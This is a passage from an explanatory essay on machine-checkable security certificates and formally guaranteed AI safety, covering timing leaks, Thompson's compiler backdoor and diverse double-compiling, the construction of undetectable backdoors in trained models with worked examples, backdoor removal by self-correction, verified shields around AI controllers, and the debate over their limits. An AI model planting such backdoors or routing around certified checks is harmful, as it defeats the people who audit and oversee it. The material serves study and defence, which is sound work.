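If someone proves both, the program's secrets can't affect its timing on that processor. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) does this in Rocq for an encryption routine on a small processor with speculation. Its theorem covers the number of cycles everything takes, so it also rules out timing leaks nobody has thought of yet, provided they change the cycle count. Because the final theorem is about the program and the processor together, nobody has to trust the contract. The theorem doesn't cover power consumption, timing differences within a cycle, or attackers with physical access.

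A company that rents ordinary servers can't get this certificate today. Reineke reports that researchers have verified only relatively simple open-source processors, because commercial designs are secret and probably too complex for current methods. Arm, Intel and the designers of RISC-V promise that certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, though on Arm and Intel processors the program must first switch on a mode that provides this. But the promises don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation.

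A wrong contract can also undermine a correct proof about software. Lau and colleagues note that the verified encryption library HACL\* assumes that multiplication takes constant time, which isn't true on some processors.

### Four conditions for a certificate

The successes and failures so far suggest that a company can replace an absence claim with a useful certificate if four conditions hold:

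- someone can state the harm in terms the system works with, such as files, addresses and calls
- every route to the harm passes a point that the restriction controls
- the property still holds when separately certified parts run together
- people can do without the designs that the checker rejects.

Memory safety meets all four, which may be why it has such a good record. An out-of-bounds read is easy to define, and in a memory-safe language every read goes through an operation that the language controls. Safe modules stay safe when linked together, and programmers can usually rewrite what the compiler rejects.

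A claim that no flaw exists can't be recast as a certificate a machine can check if the flaw depends on facts the program doesn't have. Suppose a company's service labels photographs automatically, and the company wants no misleading labels. The label "Beach, 2019" is the same text whether or not anyone took the picture on a beach in 2019, so no rule about the program's data can separate good labels from bad ones. The company could certify a related claim, that the year in the label matches the date stored in the file, but a camera with the wrong date would still produce a false label.

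Schneider warns that the rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send one. There may be many, some hidden deep in the system. For example, a program that looks up a web address passes it to a name server. An attacker who runs that server can receive a stolen password as part of an address, and a monitor that watches only the ordinary sending function would miss it.

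Two programs can each obey a rule but break it when run together. Suppose the rule is that a program can't send anything after reading a file. The first program reads a file and puts the contents in shared memory. The second never reads a file, but it sends whatever it finds in that memory. Both programs obey the rule, and the file still gets out. The monitors aren't faulty, and several monitors on one program do enforce all their rules at once, but enforcing a rule on each program doesn't enforce it on the group. Labels that follow the data from one program to the next would have caught this leak.

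Strict noninterference forbids any reply that depends on a customer's password, including "wrong password", so it rejects every working login page. Programmers therefore mark such replies as deliberate releases of information, which are exceptions to the rule. Priya's checker, for instance, accepts a release only where an explicit policy permits it. The certificate then covers everything except the marked releases, which people have to judge. If the password is a four-digit PIN, each "wrong password" reply rules out only one of 10,000 possibilities, but an attacker with unlimited guesses will eventually find the PIN.

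### The upload service, claim by claim

| Claim | Restriction | Certificate | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory errors | all the service's own code in safe Rust | the compiler's type and borrow checks | unsafe code in libraries, compiler bugs, crashes |
| No injection | the database accepts only `Query` values | the type check | harmful commands that a programmer wrote, approved exceptions |
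| No writes outside the upload folder | a sandbox, with a capability for that folder only | a check of the program's handles when it starts | damage inside the folder, bugs in the kernel |
| No leaks to other users | secrecy labels on each customer's data | an information-flow type check, or a proof about two runs | releases that the policy permits, timing |
| No timing leaks of secret codes | constant-time comparison and encryption | a check of the compiled code, and a proof about the processor | power consumption, processors without a proof |
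| Every request finishes | a total language, or loops with ranking functions | a termination check | replies that come too late |
| No wrong access rules | one short function that decides every access | a proof that the function matches a written policy and that every read uses it | a policy that permits the wrong thing |
| No misleading output | fixed messages tied to events, such as "saved" after a completed write | a proof for each message | labels, captions and anything else that depends on outside facts |
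| No vulnerability of any kind | none | none | every property that nobody has named |

The first three rows have the best prospects, and engineers already use all three. The next three are realistic for small pieces of code, such as the comparison of link codes, but hard for the whole service. For access rules and misleading output, the certificate covers only the part that someone has written down.

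The last claim, "no vulnerability of any kind," covers every property that anyone might care about, while each of the others covers one named property across all inputs. A checker needs a specified property to check, so the company can only replace this claim with a list of narrower ones and accept that the list may be incomplete.

The rows also depend on each other. A memory error in an unsafe library could overwrite a `Query` after the type check has approved it, or change the result of the access function, so the company needs the memory-safety certificate before it can fully rely on several of the others. The sandbox is an exception because it confines the program whatever goes wrong inside.

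### Moving the flaw somewhere else

Certificates work differently against mistakes than against sabotage. Suppose there are ten kinds of flaw, and an honest programmer has a 10% chance of making each, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one flaw is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

If certificates rule out eight of the ten kinds, it falls to

1 − 0.9^2 = 19%.

A hostile author chooses which flaw to plant. If there are ten kinds of flaw and certificates rule out eight, the author picks one of the other two, and the chance of a flaw stays at 100%.

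For example, a helper who can't plant a memory error in the upload service could write an access function that opens every album to accounts created at a particular second. If the company certifies the access function, the helper could write the link-code comparison so that its timing leaks the codes. Each certificate makes the attack harder to write and perhaps less powerful, but the helper can still attack through any gap that remains.

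The best reply is that the certificates leave fewer places to examine. Suppose the service has 5,000 lines of code and a reviewer has 50 hours, or 36 seconds per line. If the certificates rule out every way for a stranger to open someone's photographs except through a 100-line access function, the reviewer can spend half an hour on each of those lines. The reviewer can also ask a more precise question, which helped greatly in Anthropic's test on known logic bugs.

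This reply is convincing when the remaining flaws have to be in a known place, as with the access function. It is weaker for timing leaks, which can arise wherever the code handles a secret, and it doesn't help with kinds of flaw nobody has thought to look for. Mcilroy and colleagues observe that leading experts overlooked the design flaws behind Spectre for decades. The company can still guard against such flaws by limiting what the code can reach. A thumbnail program that receives one photograph and no passwords can't leak the passwords, whichever flaw its author chose.

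## Can the method rule out a backdoor or harmful behaviour in a trained model?

A hostile author can also leave the upload service's source code clean and put the flaw in the compiler that translates it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) explained how he had planted a backdoor this way on Unix, the operating system he helped create. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows about it control what a program does. Trained AI models can contain backdoors too, and these are harder to rule out because nobody writes a model's behaviour as code.

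### A compiler backdoor with no trace in the source

Thompson made the C compiler recognise the source code of Unix's `login` command and translate it wrongly, so that `login` accepted a password of his as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes whenever someone compiled it. He compiled this version once, installed the result and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, the installed compiler put the backdoor into every compiler it built from the clean source.

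A proof about the source code of `login` would have been correct but would not have detected this attack. David A. Wheeler developed a check against it, based on an idea of Henry Spencer's, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Let A be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source code, and A(s) the program that A produces from *s*. The check also needs a second compiler, T, which may be slow or lack features.

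1. Compile the source with the second compiler: B = T(s).
2. Compile the same source with the result: C = B(s).
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B usually differs from A because T translates source code differently. But if T compiles *s* faithfully, B does what *s* describes, so C is what a faithful compiler built from *s* would produce. If A is also faithful to *s*, it is therefore identical to C, provided that compiling the same source always gives the same output. Thompson's compiler would fail the comparison because A would contain a backdoor that C lacks. Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a Lisp compiler corrupted for the test.

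Wheeler's check replaces the claim that a compiler has no backdoor with the claim that its binary corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read the source, which may itself contain a backdoor. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which was found in 2016 to be quietly adding calls that reported on the programs it compiled. His check wouldn't normally catch that.

T must also be free of any trick that affects this comparison. The defender can choose or even write T after the attacker has finished, whereas an attacker can study a public proof checker in advance. But T has to be a real alternative. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler from which people can build a whole operating system, got identical results on three Linux distributions. All three tests used versions of GCC, so a trick common to those versions could have gone undetected. The developers later repeated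 the test with a different compiler.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A trained model's behaviour comes from its weights, numbers that a training program adjusts until the model's answers fit a set of examples. A model may have billions of weights, and a reviewer can't tell what the model will do by reading them.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it sells customers a service that changes a few digits of their application so that the model approves it.

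The first construction uses a digital signature scheme. The trainer can sign any message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. The trainer adds this check to the model, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. The model gives the answer the trainer wants if the signature is valid and answers normally otherwise.

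The bank's tests will almost certainly never trigger this backdoor. Suppose only one of the 2^256 possible 256-bit strings is a valid signature for a given message. A tester who tried a billion strings a second for a billion years would try about 2^85 of them. The probability that the review finds the flaw, *d* in the formula for a clean review, is therefore practically zero, and the bank is virtually as unsure after the tests as before.

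This backdoor is black-box undetectable, meaning no efficient test can find it by querying the model. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Someone who inspects the weights might recognise the signature check, but that wouldn't help them find an input that triggers the backdoor.

A little further training won't necessarily damage the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the usual training method. A bank that tried further training would presumably find the lack of change suspicious.

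### Tampering only with the random numbers

A white-box undetectable backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed one for a simple kind of network, which approves an application *x* if

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) > 0.

The training program draws the numbers *g* and *b* at random, then fits the weights *w* to the examples. A dishonest trainer draws each *g* so that its product with a secret vector *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign. Here is the effect on a network with two terms, with weights 1 and 2.

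| Application | First term | Second term | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 | 2 cos(2π × 0.4) = −1.62 | −0.81 | refuse |
| *x* + *k* | cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81 | 2 cos(2π × 0.9) = 1.62 | 0.81 | approve |

To anyone who doesn't know *k*, the doctored numbers look like ordinary random ones. An efficient way to tell them apart would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

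| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | any classifier | two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Hidden from someone who has | the model's answers | the weights, training data and random numbers |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | lattice problems are hard (for the other kind of network, a problem about hidden patterns in data) |
| Can others copy the trigger? | no | yes, from one application before and after the change |

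If the bank borrows Wheeler's idea and repeats the training with the same data and random numbers, it gets exactly the same weights, including the backdoor. The flaw is in the random numbers, which are part of the model's equivalent of source code, and no reviewer can tell them from honestly generated ones.

The result rules out a detector for these networks. It also rules out an efficient program that certifies honest models from their weights alone, because such a program would be a detector. A certificate is still possible if it uses more than the finished model. For example, the bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only a customer who knows which training program to ask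 for, so it doesn't help a bank that relies on the trainer's expertise to choose one.

The white-box constructions cover networks far simpler than a language model, and the researchers left open whether these backdoors can survive further training. But the constructions show that when the trainer is untrusted, an inspection that finds no backdoor can provide no evidence that the network is free of one, even if the inspector sees everything.

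### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some backdoors can be removed without being detected. The approach comes from self-correction, a technique that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed for ordinary programs in 1990.

Suppose a program should compute f(x) = 7x and give the remainder after division by 101. Its author has planted wrong answers at *x* = 20, where the right answer is 39, and at *x* = 31. The function is linear, so for any *u*,

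f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u),

again taking remainders. To find f(20), the user never asks for it directly. The user picks a random *u* from 0 to 100, asks for f(u) and f(20 − u), and adds the answers.

| *u* | 20 − *u* | Program's answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 58 | 37 and 2 | 39 |
| 5 | 15 | 35 and 4 | 39 |
| 90 | 31 | 24 and 50 (should be 15) | 74 |

The majority answer is 39, which is correct. Taken alone, *u* and 20 − *u* are each equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the author can't aim the errors at the input the user cares about. With two bad inputs out of 101, a sum is wrong at most 4% of the time. If the user takes the majority of 11 sums, at least six would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is below

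462 × 0.04^6 ≈ 2 in a million,

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six sums out of 11. The program has to be a fixed function, because one that remembered earlier questions could adapt its answers.

Random tests could easily miss two bad inputs, but they can establish that the program is right on most inputs. Self-correction turns this average-case result into a guarantee for every input.

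### Which learned functions qualify?

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extended this to trained models. Its methods need only the model's answers and assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate on average, which the user can test. They must also assume something about the true answers, which nature determines and the attacker can't change.

| True answers are close to | What the user gets |
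|---|---|
| a function of yes-or-no inputs that consists of a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree | a whole new model |
| a linear function of real numbers | one corrected answer at a time |
| a polynomial of low degree | one corrected answer at a time |

In the first case, an algorithm queries the suspect model and lists its strong patterns. Because the model is accurate on average, the list must include every pattern that matters, wherever the attacker put the errors. The user then measures each pattern's strength from fresh data and builds a new model from those measurements, so the attacker's choices don't affect it.

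When the inputs are real numbers from a limited region, rather than remainders, *x* − *u* may fall outside that region, where nobody has tested the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line with *x*, each equally likely to fall anywhere in the region, and extend the line through the model's answers at those points back to *x*.

This magnifies small errors. If the two points are at distances 0.9 and 1.0 from *x* and the model's answers there are *y*₁ and *y*₂, the estimate at *x* is

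10y₁ − 9y₂.

If each answer is off by 0.01, the estimate can be off by 0.19. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies near the edge, so two random points tend to be at similar distances from a point in the middle. The error grows roughly in proportion to the number of input variables, and much faster for polynomials. A refined method reduces the error for linear functions if the noise in the true data is harmless.

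A bank whose loan decisions really follow a linear score could use this today, but a language model's user can't. Nobody knows how to turn "write an upload service" into random, unrelated requests whose answers can be combined into the right program, and the correct answers to such requests have no known linear or polynomial form.

### Certifying what surrounds the model

Another approach leaves the model unexamined and restricts the system it acts through, as limited permissions do for AI agents. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a general form of this with three parts:

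- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee has to be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can leave out whatever doesn't matter to the specification. If something that does matter is uncertain, the model should include more possible outcomes rather than fewer.

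Suppose an AI model controls the pump of an open water tank that must never hold more than 100 litres. The world model states that rain adds at most 3 litres a minute and that the gauge is wrong by at most 1 litre. Each minute the AI asks to pump in *u* litres, and a small program allows this only if

reading + 1 + u + 3 ≤ 100.

If the gauge reads 90, the program lets the AI add up to 6 litres. If the AI requests more, the program instead opens a drain that removes 3 litres. An approved request leaves room for the worst rain and gauge error, and the drain removes as much as the rain can add. The level therefore stays at or below 100 litres in both cases, and this invariant holds even if the AI has a backdoor.

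If the rain exceeds 3 litres with a probability of at most one in a billion each minute, the chance of an overflow within a year is at most

525,600 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.05%.

All of this depends on the world model. If leaves block the drain, the tank can overflow even though every step of the proof is correct.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a more direct approach. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automatic tool to turn the algorithm the network had learned into Python code, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. A user who runs the code instead of the network avoids any backdoor in the network. The speaker calls this a toy example, and it works because addition has a short specification. The speaker also proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task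 about as well as a human expert, without quantitative safety bounds. Selling drugs without such bounds is already illegal.

A more recent and less ambitious framework, published in 2026 and written in Lean, certifies the ordinary, deterministic code around a language model but makes no claim about the model itself. For an agent, the code checks stated conditions before and after each action. For a written answer, it keeps the part it can certify and logs the claims it dropped. Lean's kernel checks each certificate, but the listed assumptions include judgements by a model or a person, such as whether a document supports a claim. If such a judgement is wrong, a valid certificate can accompany a false answer.

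### Can anyone write the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that such guarantees will cover the threats people worry about most. He is responding to Dalrymple and colleagues and to *Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hope for safety proofs about machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers.

His first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, which only roughly match the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification covered bugs in the code, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even a perfect proof would leave the other 80%.

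Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

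Some harms are hard to specify even if the physics is simple. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine they received is the one the proof describes. Wheeler's comparison solves this for a compiler, because anyone can compare two files bit by bit. Hardware has no such easy test. Wheeler describes a backdoor that researchers built into a processor in 2016. Such a backdoor can be as small as one logic gate, and a single employee at a chip factory could add it. Users of an online chatbot are worse off, because they have no way to confirm that a proof applies to the system answering them.

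The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is by a developer of Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing tool. He likes formal methods but thinks many papers claim too much for them. He considers even a small language model, with a few billion weights, far too large for verification tools. He also objects that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches reality. He would rather put that effort into studying the threats directly.

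The speaker broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for work on the safety of AI models. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit code at many tasks. And a system that only gives advice becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop that carries out the advice.

### Where the two sides part

One reply to Dickson is that he attacks a broader claim than the proposals need. A DNA synthesiser could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens by comparing requested sequences with a list, without having to predict what the DNA does in a body. AI chips could similarly be made to provably stop working outside a set area or after a set time. These claims resemble the ones that have worked in software, because someone can define the harm and every route to it has to pass through a particular machine.

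Proponents also reply, as designers of restricted software do to Rice's theorem, that engineers can build new systems for the purpose instead of verifying whatever exists. Nor does every proof about a physical system require a simulation. The energy of an ideal spring with stiffness *k* stays at its starting value *E*, so its displacement *x* never exceeds

|x| ≤ √(2E/k),

however long it swings. The difficulty is that nobody has found a comparable conserved quantity for a brain or a large neural network.

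Critics raise a harder problem for a world in which infrastructure accepts an AI's requests only with a proof. Suppose an agent sends a database on the internet a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. A proof that the agent harms nobody would need an accurate model of that database and of every other system the agent might affect. It is much easier to prove that the agent can't reach the database, but then the agent can't use the database either.

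In 2024 some proponents predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, and the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests they were about right. That leaves much of the dispute unsettled, because Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. He thought the hard parts were modelling and specification, where progress has been much slower. The large results of 2026 are proofs about software, such as those for the 123 open-source libraries. In late 2025 the writer of a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI renamed it and narrowed its focus to securing AI with formal methods, because he saw more value in work that is relatively easy and uncontroversial.

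Proponents and critics disagree about how much of the danger has to pass through machines that people can redesign. Proponents want to protect software, chips and laboratory equipment, and expect this to stop even a hostile AI from doing much of its damage. Critics answer that a capable AI could build its own equipment, and that the most serious threats involve people and living things directly. A synthesiser that blocks a list of pathogens supports the proponents' case, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a newly designed pathogen that isn't on the list. When a chatbot talks someone into doing harm, a machine could check only the text, and nobody has a specification that separates harmful persuasion from honest advice.
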